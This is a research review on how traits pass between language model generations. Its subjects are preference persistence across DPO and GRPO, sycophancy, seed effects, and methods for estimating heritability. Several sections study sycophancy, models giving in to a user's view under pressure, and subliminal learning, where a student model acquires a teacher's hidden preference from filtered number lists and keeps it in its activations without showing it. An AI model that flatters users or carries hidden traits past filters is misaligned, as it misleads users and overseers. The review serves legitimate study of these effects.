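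Their training used three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The five training paths were supervised fine-tuning alone and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order.

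If a model's answer matches the first group's majority on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. A score of 0.5 means it sides with both groups equally often. Training usually exaggerated the imbalance in the mixture. For example, after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that was 60% Democratic, Llama sided with the Democrats 72% of the time. On questions that covered the same material as the training data, average exaggeration was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and demographic trait. On new questions, preferences still shifted with the mixture, but usually by less than the mixture did.

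Liu and colleagues then tested whether further training could remove a preference. The table shows the results for a Llama model first trained only on Republican answers. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Second round of training | Still Republican | Neutral | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0–40% Democratic answers | 50% | 60–100% |
| DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
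| GRPO | 0–100% | Never | Never |

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven Llama starting models to equal agreement when the new mixture was close to balanced, however strong the first preference was. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo. DPO retained more of the first preference, so the new data had to clearly favor the opposite preference to cancel it. Training sequences that combined DPO and GRPO generally retained the most. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture.

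GRPO may preserve a strong preference because it learns only from differences between the model's own answers. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and each was reinforced according to how far its reward $r_i$ was from the average:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If all eight answers are Republican, they earn much the same reward, so the model has little to learn from. It can't be rewarded for a Democratic answer it never produces. GRPO was more effective on a Llama model that had first learned only Democratic answers. That model became neutral when at most 20% of the answers in the GRPO data were Democratic.

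Two models with the same preference may also respond differently to pressure because of earlier preferences that the agreement score doesn't show. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore the question and give the other side's answer. Models that had been neutral before a second stage made them Democratic switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for models that had favored the Democrats throughout.

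These results qualify the idea that biases come mostly from the base model. A trait may persist from the base model through ordinary fine-tuning but change when the data targets it, and the training method affects how much of it remains. If the same holds for successive versions, a developer who continues from an earlier model's weights with DPO or GRPO would preserve more of its preferences than one who uses fresh supervised fine-tuning.

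But the study is about what models prefer, not how coherent their preferences are, and part of what the models learned may have been to pick particular answer numbers. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, agreement with a group usually fell, rather than rose, as the group's share of the training data increased. A model with a stable opinion would have picked the same answer in its new position.

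Student models also acquired the preferences from their teachers' answers to ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions, but the effect was small. Teachers trained toward opposite groups differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in their agreement scores, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

### One base, several training routes

Researchers can also keep the base fixed and vary only the post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's view. It recorded which questions each model gave in on under pressure, then tried to predict this pattern after controlling for the model's answers without pressure. The model's own checkpoint after DPO predicted most of the pattern. A model with different post-training from the same base predicted far less, and the base itself predicted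 the least.

This result does not necessarily contradict the cross-tuning result, because the comparisons differ. Models tuned from the same base could share a general tendency to give in under pressure but give in on different questions. Subtracting the answers given without pressure may also remove part of what the models inherited from the base. The training route matters too. For five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, the base predicted between 33% and 94% of the pattern.

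Post-training may also activate a weakness that already exists in the base model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In most of the models, four kinds of hint relied largely on the same few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in a text. Those heads already existed after pretraining. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, was enough to activate them in a chat format. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in almost every comparison.

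Researchers disagree about what base models do before this training. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the base models they tested followed hints in plain text, whereas *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never did. Differences in prompts, models or scoring could explain the different results. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that pretraining and later training both contribute. One component of the bias it measured stayed close to its pretrained level, while another kept growing. Total bias rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

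### When only the seed differs

Models with the same base, data and method can also differ because of the random seed. In the cross-tuning experiment, three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 that differed only in seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. Two leaned strongly against the existing option and one leaned toward it. Their MMLU scores were almost identical, at 45% or 46%. Some traits are more stable. Liu and colleagues found that agreement scores typically varied between seeds by about 0.01 to 0.08.

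In a study with one offspring per parent, such differences could easily look like a failure of inheritance. Averaging several offspring reduces the problem. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.4, averaging three offspring gives a standard error of 0.23, and averaging 16 gives 0.1.

Seeds matter in pretraining too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs of Pythia at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how far apart two runs' predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

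$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to $w$ as the next token. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical. If one run gives "oak" a probability of 0.8 and "elm" 0.2, and the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19.

At first, all the runs made nearly uniform predictions. From about step 16 to step 256 of training, they converged as each learned how common different words are. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though every run was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never really did. By the end of training, the runs made fairly similar predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were further apart than at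 the start.

Other research suggests that a seed can have lasting effects. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which repeated pretraining runs were broadly similar except for a few outliers, and other work in which models retained a fingerprint of their training seed.

The cross-tuning evidence can't separate the effects of a pretraining recipe from chance in a single pretraining run, because Itzhak and colleagues varied the seed only during fine-tuning and had one copy of each base. A trait that follows OLMo's weights might come from the recipe, and a fresh run would then probably reproduce it, but if it came from chance, only models that start from those weights would have it. To find out, researchers could pretrain the same model with several seeds, fine-tune every copy on the same data and compare their coherence. Pythia provides ten such pretraining runs per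 size, but the largest of these models has only 410 million weights and may be too weak to make meaningful choices.

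## Can a successor acquire traits from text its predecessor wrote?

Developers often train a new model partly on text by an earlier one. They can filter out passages that express traits they don't want to pass on, but the new model may still acquire those traits from the remaining text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, student models shifted slightly toward their teacher models' political leanings after training on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, including mathematics questions. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait from text that has no visible connection to it.

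### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in a paper first posted in 2025. *Subliminal Learning*, a summary by the chip company Graphcore, describes the steps. The researchers made a teacher with some trait, for example by instructing GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that was badly formatted or alluded to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than it did before fine-tuning, although it never saw the instruction and the fine-tuning data did not mention birds. The researchers demonstrated this with five animals and five trees.

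The order of the numbers mattered. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), much less of the preference reached the student when the researchers shuffled the numbers across all the replies. The student also had to resemble the teacher closely. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5. Scientific American likewise describes transfer only between very similar networks, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Qwen2.5's failure to learn the trait suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could decode.

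A toy model with two weights shows how a student could acquire a preference from numbers its teacher wrote. Suppose the model's tendency to write a certain number is $w_1 + w_2$ and its tendency to name owls is $w_1$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $w_1$ by 1, so its number score also rises by 1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns only to match the number score will raise both weights by 0.5, because both affect that score equally, and its owl score will rise by 0.5 as well. In a different model, the owl score might depend only on a third weight, and learning the same numbers would leave the owl score unchanged.

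Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for small training steps. Let $d$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes with each weight. Suppose a student with the same starting weights takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs. If the step reduces the squared difference between those outputs, it changes the student's weights by approximately a positive multiple of $J^\top J d$, and

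$$d \cdot (J^\top J d) = \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher, whatever text the student learns from, but it can be at right angles to the teacher's change, in which case nothing transfers. The proof doesn't cover students that start from different weights from the teacher.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes a more specific mechanism. In a trained model, the probabilities of unrelated tokens such as "owl" and "087" may be linked, so that raising one also raises the other.

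### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

In their cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA multiplies two small matrices together, and its rank is their inner dimension. A higher rank allows fine-tuning to change the model in more ways.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank of students made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often each student named its teacher's favorite animal.

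| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The effect peaked at a different rank for each animal and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the student reproduces the teacher's numbers by acquiring the preference behind them, and that otherwise it may learn only the numbers.

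The effect also depended on the system prompt. The owl student trained at rank 64 named owls 21.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 1.0% with an empty one. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B. They couldn't test their explanation on the GPT models, which had given the most consistent results, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

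The October 2026 study by Tang and colleagues challenges both the LoRA explanation and the need for shared weights. It covers base models, mainly Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with 1 billion. Each student learned from a biased teacher's numbers, and control students learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The researchers then compared the probabilities both groups gave to the teacher's animal. In the table, "starting weights" means the random weights before pretraining, and the last column covers only students that beat every control.

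| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
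| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

(The published Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers trained two new ones.)

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than would be expected by chance. Transfer therefore does not require a shared pretrained model, but it is much stronger with one. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that had damaged the students' ability to predict ordinary text.

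Tang and colleagues found transfer in the small Pythia model even when they fine-tuned all its weights, so transfer doesn't require LoRA either. However, Nief and colleagues counted animal names in the answers of chat models more than 40 times as large as that Pythia model, while Tang and colleagues measured probabilities in base models. Calling the effect an "artifact" seems too strong in general, but full fine-tuning may still remove it in the chat models.

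The models may carry the signal in different ways. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random, weighted by how often the biased teacher began a reply with it. This text still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo, so how often each number appears matters more in some models than in others.

A preference passed more readily between different models when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These experiments included transfer between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations that probably don't share weights. But the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. Removing those names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained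 between the 160-million-weight Pythia teacher and the 410-million-weight Pythia student. Traits may also transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports this, with some caveats, for favorable attitudes to places and people.

### Ten generations of owls

The studies discussed so far stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference across ten generations of models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short exchanges in which every answer mentions owls. Each teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only replies made up of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on those replies, then wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. Since no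 generation inherited its predecessor's weights, the preference could pass only through the numbers.

The researchers asked every model 20 questions that call for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mention owls. All the teachers' answers did, while none of the original model's 300 answers did. Across the three lineages, the rate was 55.6% in generation one and 21.1% in generation ten. Over the nine steps between them, the average factor per generation was

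$$\left(\frac{0.211}{0.556}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.90$$

The drop from 100% to 55.6% differs from the later ones because the teachers learned from text about owls, while all the later models learned from numbers. The decline then slowed, from an average factor of 0.86 per generation over generations one to five to 0.93 over generations five to ten. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference will fall to zero or level off. At a constant factor of 0.90, about 7% of answers in generation twenty would mention owls, but a curve that levels off at about 23% fits the data slightly better.

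Vo and colleagues chose the first teacher in advance but picked the other two because most of their replies passed the filter:

| Lineage | Teacher's replies that passed the filter | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 65.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Chosen for high retention | 96.5% | 58.3% | 18.3% |
| Chosen for high retention | 86.7% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

The share of replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. The factor of 0.90 therefore describes these three lineages, not what a randomly chosen teacher would produce.

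In a control lineage, the teacher answered the number prompts mostly in words, which left only 444 usable replies. Its first student mentioned owls hardly more often than the original model did. The shortage of data could explain this failure, because when the researchers gave students only 444 replies from the teacher they had chosen in advance, the rate of owl mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an older set of questions. Cloud and colleagues had avoided this problem by training every student on 10,000 examples.

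Vo and colleagues ran another control, the neutral lineage, by repeating the procedure with a parent that had never learned about owls. They ran it for only two generations, so this control can't rule out slow changes that might appear later in any chain.

### Present inside, absent from the answers

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. For each lineage, they used the other two teachers to find the direction $v$ in which owl training had moved the activations. They then measured how far a student had moved in that direction from the original model:

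$$\text{score} = v \cdot (h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

where $h$ is a model's list of activations at the end of the prompt. In generation ten, this score was still about 58% of the teacher's in one of the later layers, while the students mentioned owls only 21% as often as the teachers.

The gap was wider when the researchers removed the system prompt. None of the 180 answers from generation ten mentioned an owl, but the activation score was positive for all 20 questions in every lineage. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers.

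A positive score alone is weak evidence that the preference is still there. The students also scored positively on a decoy direction built only from prompts about dolphins. With the usual system prompt, the lineage whose teacher had left only 444 replies also scored positively, even though its students had not picked up the preference.

Steering provides better evidence. The researchers took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. Without a system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students themselves never mentioned owls without one. Differences taken from the two control lineages had no such effect. A student's answers under one system prompt may therefore not show a trait it has acquired, so a study of inherited coherence would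 need to test several system prompts.

The experiment covers one harmless preference, one model and one fine-tuning method. Each generation also starts from the same original model, which favors transfer because teacher and student match closely. Vo and colleagues suggest that a preference might instead grow if each student continued from its predecessor's weights, but they did not test this.

### Copying errors in self-replicating models

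Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied a more literal kind of inheritance. Each model has memorized the text of one computer program, and most of the models have only about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Running the program trains a new model on the program's own text. The new model then writes out what it has learned, which becomes the program for the next generation. Any mistake in the output can be passed on.

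In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the rest broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which are copied with the code but don't affect how it runs. One viable offspring had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 children of one of them.

Training teaches each model to reproduce the exact words of the misspelled comment, which has no effect on anything else the model does. The model therefore inherits a text rather than a way of behaving. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the training text never contains the trait the model acquires.

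Another of Hintze's experiments tested both kinds of inheritance in a general-purpose model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The child started from random weights and learned to match its parent's next-token probabilities on about 2 billion tokens of text the parent generated. It also trained on writing out the program, which it copied almost perfectly. But on standard benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance. If the parent had scored 55% on questions with four options, for example, the child would have scored about 35%.

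The child was more likely to keep the facts its parent was most confident about. If the same is true of preferences, a child may keep its parent's strong preferences but lose the weak ones. A coherence test made up of easy comparisons would then miss most of the loss.

### From one preference to many choices

A student's preference for owls is weak evidence that its preferences are coherent. Fifty animals form 1,225 pairs, of which only 49 include the owl, and 19,600 sets of three, of which 1,176 (6%) include it. A student that always chose the owl couldn't make circular choices within those 1,176 sets, but it could still choose at random between any two other animals.

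Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured changes across a wider range of options. They used 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colors, and gave each teacher one favorite. After training a student on the teacher's unrelated text, they calculated how much the probability of every option had changed:

$$\text{gain}(z \to z') = \text{average of } \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')}$$

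Here $z$ is the teacher's favorite, $z'$ is the option the student might name, and the average is over ten questions.

The probabilities of similar options tended to rise together. In one case, a teacher whose favorite color was emerald raised the student's probability of naming green by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favorite. The pattern appeared even in Llama 3.1 8B, where Nief and colleagues had found almost no transfer when they counted the animals the model named. Transfer is therefore broader than a test of one favorite suggests, at least when teacher and student come from the same model, as they always did in this study.

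Whether a broad shift of this kind affects coherence depends on what the student learns. Suppose a teacher always follows one ranking, and the student independently reverses each of its pairwise choices with probability $q$. Three options become circular if the student reverses only the choice between the best and the worst, or if it reverses only the other two. The probability of this is

$$(1-q)^2 q + q^2(1-q) = q(1-q)$$

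If a student independently reverses each of its teacher's choices with probability $q = 0.1$, 9% of the sets of three become circular. If each later student treats its predecessor's choices in the same way, the figure rises by the tenth generation to almost 25%, the rate for coin flips. A student that instead learns a slightly altered ranking might also reverse 10% of the choices, but none of its sets of three would be circular. Both students would agree with the teacher 90% of the time, although only the first would have become less coherent.

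### Teachers with the same preferences but different coherence

None of these experiments set out to compare teachers that differ in coherence but not in what they prefer. Researchers could build such teachers from one base model by training them on different choices among the same options. The difficulty is to keep the preferences equal. If a teacher always makes the same choice between two options, reversing a few of its choices to create circles also changes how often some options win. Probabilistic choices avoid this problem:

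| | Consistent teacher | Circular teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 60% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 60% | 90% |
| Chooses A over C | 60% | 30% |
| Average win rate of A | 60% | 60% |
| Average win rate of B | 50% | 50% |
| Average win rate of C | 40% | 40% |

Both teachers favor A, then B, then C on average, but the circular teacher usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It is also more decisive than the consistent teacher. A third teacher with the consistent teacher's ranking but more decisive choices would help show whether students had acquired circularity or just decisiveness.

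The researchers would first check how the teachers choose among options that were not in their training. If the teachers don't differ on those options, they have only memorized different answers. The teachers' training documents should also have the same format. Tang and colleagues found that stating a preference at the start of each document instead of the end substantially reduced what the students acquired, even though the teacher remained about as biased.

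Each teacher would then write number lists or other text with no choices in it. Fresh copies of the base model would be trained on equal amounts of that text and given the same coherence test, along with copies trained on text from an unaltered teacher. If the consistent teacher's students were more coherent than the circular teacher's, while their average win rates for the options remained the same, that would be evidence that coherence can pass through text. If the base model is already highly coherent, the clearest sign would be the circular teacher's students becoming less coherent.

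The study would probably have to be large, because only a small part of the difference between Liu and colleagues' teachers reached their students. If the two groups of students had mean coherence scores 2 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group, the researchers would need about 35 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They should also use several teachers of each kind, since the eight owl teachers show how much the seed alone can matter.

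A positive result would still apply only to students built from the same base model as their teachers. The researchers could repeat the test with separately pretrained students. If the effect disappeared, a developer who pretrains each new version from scratch would be unlikely to pass on coherence in this way.

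## How could the heritability of coherence be estimated?

The studies of coherence by Mazeika, Ajayi, Wasson and their colleagues don't estimate its heritability. Biologists have several methods for doing so, and each needs different information:

| Method | What researchers must know about ancestry | What they must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-offspring regression | The parent of each offspring | The coherence of both models on the same test |
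| Variance components | The base model and recipe behind each model | The coherence of several models per base and recipe, trained with different seeds |
| Phylogenetic signal | A full family tree, with the length of each branch | The coherence of about 20 or more models at the ends of the branches |

### Regressing offspring on parents

The most direct method is to plot the offspring's scores against their parents' and fit a straight line. If parent $i$ scores $x_i$ and its offspring scores $y_i$, the slope of the line is

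$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

A slope of 1 means that parents ten points above average tend to have offspring ten points above average. With a slope of 0, a parent's score doesn't help predict its offspring's.

A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so the slope for one parent is half the heritability, and geneticists double it. They can also use the average of the two parents' scores. That average has half the variance of a single parent's score but the same covariance with the child's, so the slope is twice as large and, as Gymrek Lab's *Measuring heritability in related individuals* explains, estimates heritability directly.

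A virus has one parent and copies its whole genome, so the slope of a parent-offspring regression doesn't need to be doubled to estimate heritability. Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* to estimate how much of the variation in the amount of HIV in patients' blood is due to the virus itself. A model fine-tuned from one set of weights is more like a virus than a child, so a slope of 0.4 should be read as a heritability of 0.4, not 0.8.

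A merged model has two parents, which may contribute unequally. If the first supplies a share $w$ of the weights, the parents' scores are unrelated, and coherence blends in the same proportions as the weights, the slopes for the two parents are

$$b_1 = w\,h^2, \qquad b_2 = (1-w)\,h^2$$

where $h^2$ is the usual symbol for heritability. With a heritability of 0.8 and a 70/30 merge, the slopes are 0.56 and 0.24. The assumption about blending may well be false, since averaging two coherent models' weights could produce an incoherent one.

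Heritability estimates for HIV also depend on how much the virus has changed between parent and offspring. Among pairs of patients whose viruses differed by less than 0.5%, Bachmann and colleagues estimated a heritability of 32% to 46%. When they included pairs with more distant viruses, some estimates fell to 8%. Similarly, a model might keep most of its parent's coherence after a few hours of fine-tuning but very little after months of post-training, so researchers should report the two cases separately.

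Errors in the parents' coherence scores also lower the slope. If those scores have a reliability of 0.5, a true slope of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Errors in the offspring's scores scatter the points around the line but don't change its slope on average.

### A common trend that looks like inheritance

Here are invented coherence scores for three families over three generations:

| Family | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
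|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 72 | 81 |
| B | 58 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 68 | 82 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 81 |

These scores give six parent-offspring pairs, starting with 62 and 72. The slope formula has a numerator of 167 and a denominator of 166, so the slope is 1.01 and coherence appears to be completely heritable.

But every family improved by about ten points per generation. The second-generation parents outscored the first-generation ones, and their offspring outscored the earlier offspring, simply because they all came later. To remove this trend, we subtract each generation's average:

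| Family | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The numerator is now 2 and the denominator is 16, so the slope is only about 0.13. A model's family hardly helps to predict whether it will beat its contemporaries.

The new estimate is very uncertain. The slope is 0.5 from the first generation to the second and −0.25 from the second to the third. The standard error for all six pairs is about 0.45, and with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.6. We can detect the mistake in the first estimate with only three families, but we would need more to establish the true value.

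Real models rarely come in neat generations. Researchers could instead use models from other families to estimate the coherence score expected for a model's release date, then subtract that from the model's actual score. They could also adjust for capability, but if a parent passes on coherence and coherence makes the offspring more capable, the adjustment would hide some of the inheritance.

### Separating base, recipe and chance

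Another approach divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. If several models share each combination of base $i$ and recipe $j$, and differ only in seed $k$, their scores are

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + B_i + R_j + (BR)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $B_i$ and $R_j$ are the effects of the base and recipe, $(BR)_{ij}$ is any extra effect of combining them, and $e_{ijk}$ is the effect of the seed and measurement error. If these effects are independent, the base's share of the variance is

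$$\frac{V_B}{V_B+V_R+V_{BR}+V_e}$$

Researchers need to train several models from each base with different seeds, because chance alone makes the bases' averages differ. Suppose they use one recipe to train four models from each base, and find a variance of 30 between the bases' averages and 20 among models from the same base. Averaging four models leaves a quarter of the chance variance, or 5, so the real variance between bases is 25. The base therefore accounts for 25/45, or 56%, of the total variance. With one model per base, the researchers would see a total variance of about 45 and couldn't tell how much of it came from the base.

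The number of base models also matters. Itzhak and colleagues crossed two base models with two datasets in their cross-tuning experiment, but two models give only a very rough idea of how much base models vary in general.

Bachmann and colleagues applied the same principle to pairs of patients. They divided the variance between pairs by the total variance and got nearly the same heritability as with regression. This method can also correct for characteristics such as age and sex in both patients, whereas adding them to a parent-offspring regression corrects only for their effect on the offspring. For language models, the equivalent characteristics might be size and release date.

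Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a template for dividing up differences between developers. They analyzed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 with the equation

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and $c_i$ is the amount of computation used to train it. The terms $\delta_t$ and $\nu_j$ are the effects of the release period and the developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

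Across all 809 models, training computation explained 32% of the variation. The developer explained 14% to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and the release period 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% was unexplained. Models from the same developer could differ greatly. After accounting for developer and release period, a model from the ten main developers at the 90th percentile of training efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

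These factors overlap, so Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the equation. Suppose computation alone explains 30% of the variation, the developer alone 25%, and both together 40%. Computation adds 30 points if it enters first and 15 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 22.5 points. The developer gets the remaining 17.5. The decomposition divides credit fairly, but it doesn't identify causes. If a parent's weights and its developer's recipe nearly always occur together, each will get about half the credit even if only one of them affects coherence.

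A study of coherence would also need to change the equation used by Mertens and colleagues. They count teacher models among a developer's proprietary advantages, so their developer effect combines the training recipe with inheritance through text generated by teachers. Their equation has no term for the base model either, although 770 of the models they drew on came from only 211 bases. Adding a term for each base and recording each model's teachers would help separate inheritance from the rest of the developer's influence.

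### Using a whole family tree

Regression uses one step of descent at a time. Phylogenetic signal is the tendency of close relatives on a tree to resemble each other more than distant ones. Two common measures of it are Blomberg's $K$ and Pagel's $\lambda$. Both start from the assumption of Brownian motion, in which a trait is equally likely to move up or down as it passes along the branches. Models that separated recently should therefore have similar scores, because they have had little time to drift apart.

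Let $C$ be a table in which the entry for two models is the length of the history they shared before they separated, and the entry for a model with itself is its whole history. If $x$ is the list of $n$ scores and $\hat a$ is their average after allowing for the tree, then

$$\text{MSE}_0 = \frac{(x-\hat a)^\top (x-\hat a)}{n-1}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{(x-\hat a)^\top C^{-1} (x-\hat a)}{n-1}$$

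$$K = \frac{(\text{MSE}_0/\text{MSE})_{\text{observed}}}{(\text{MSE}_0/\text{MSE})_{\text{expected}}}$$

$\text{MSE}_0$ is the ordinary scatter of the scores. $\text{MSE}$ is the scatter after allowing for the resemblance the tree predicts, so it is small when close relatives have similar scores. $K$ is 1 if relatives are as similar as Brownian motion predicts, above 1 if they are more similar, and below 1 if they are less similar.

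For example, consider two pairs of siblings, where the siblings in each pair share three quarters of their history. If one pair scores 60 and 62 and the other 78 and 80, $K$ is about 2.2. If the same four scores are instead paired as 60 with 78 and 62 with 80, $K$ is only about 0.3.

$\lambda$ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies all the shared histories in $C$. Researchers choose the value that makes the observed scores most probable. A value of 1 leaves the tree unchanged, while 0 turns it into a star in which no two models share any history. In the example, the original tree predicts a correlation of 0.75 between siblings, and a $\lambda$ of 0.4 would reduce this to 0.3.

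A permutation test checks whether the resemblance could be due to chance. Researchers shuffle the scores among the models thousands of times and count how often the shuffled scores fit the tree at least as well as the real ones. Four models are far too few, because their scores can be paired in only three ways, so even the best arrangement would occur by chance a third of the time. In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, an introduction for linguists, Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) warn that $\lambda$ can be unreliable with fewer than 20 languages.

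The family tree must be built from information other than the trait being studied, or the reasoning is circular. *Phylogenetic signal in phonotactics* (Macklin-Cordes, Bowern and Round, 2020) used such an independent tree to test whether sound patterns in 111 Australian language varieties reflect their history.

Simulation can relate $K$ and $\lambda$ to heritability, which neither measures directly. In *How effectively can HIV phylogenies be used to measure heritability?*, Shirreff, Alizon and colleagues (2013) simulated scores on a known tree with heritabilities from 0 to 1 and checked which values produced a signal like the one in their data. None of the methods they tested had much power to detect a heritability below 0.4. In the one group of Dutch patients where they found a significant signal, the best estimate was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.63.

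Brownian motion may be a poor description of coherence anyway. If a developer trains every model toward the same standard, scores don't wander freely. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model adds a pull toward a target. In a simple version for one generation, the offspring's score is

$$y = x + \alpha(\theta - x) + \text{random change}$$

where $\theta$ is the target and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. If the target is 90 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, a parent that scores 60 will have offspring that score 84 on average, and a parent that scores 80 will have offspring that score 88. A gap of 20 points shrinks to four, so the parent-offspring slope is 0.2, or $1-\alpha$. If coherence were purely inherited, $\alpha$ would be 0. If the recipe produced it anew each time, $\alpha$ would be close to 1 and the target would depend on the recipe. If models converged, the target would rise with capability in every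 family.

### How traits change along real pedigrees

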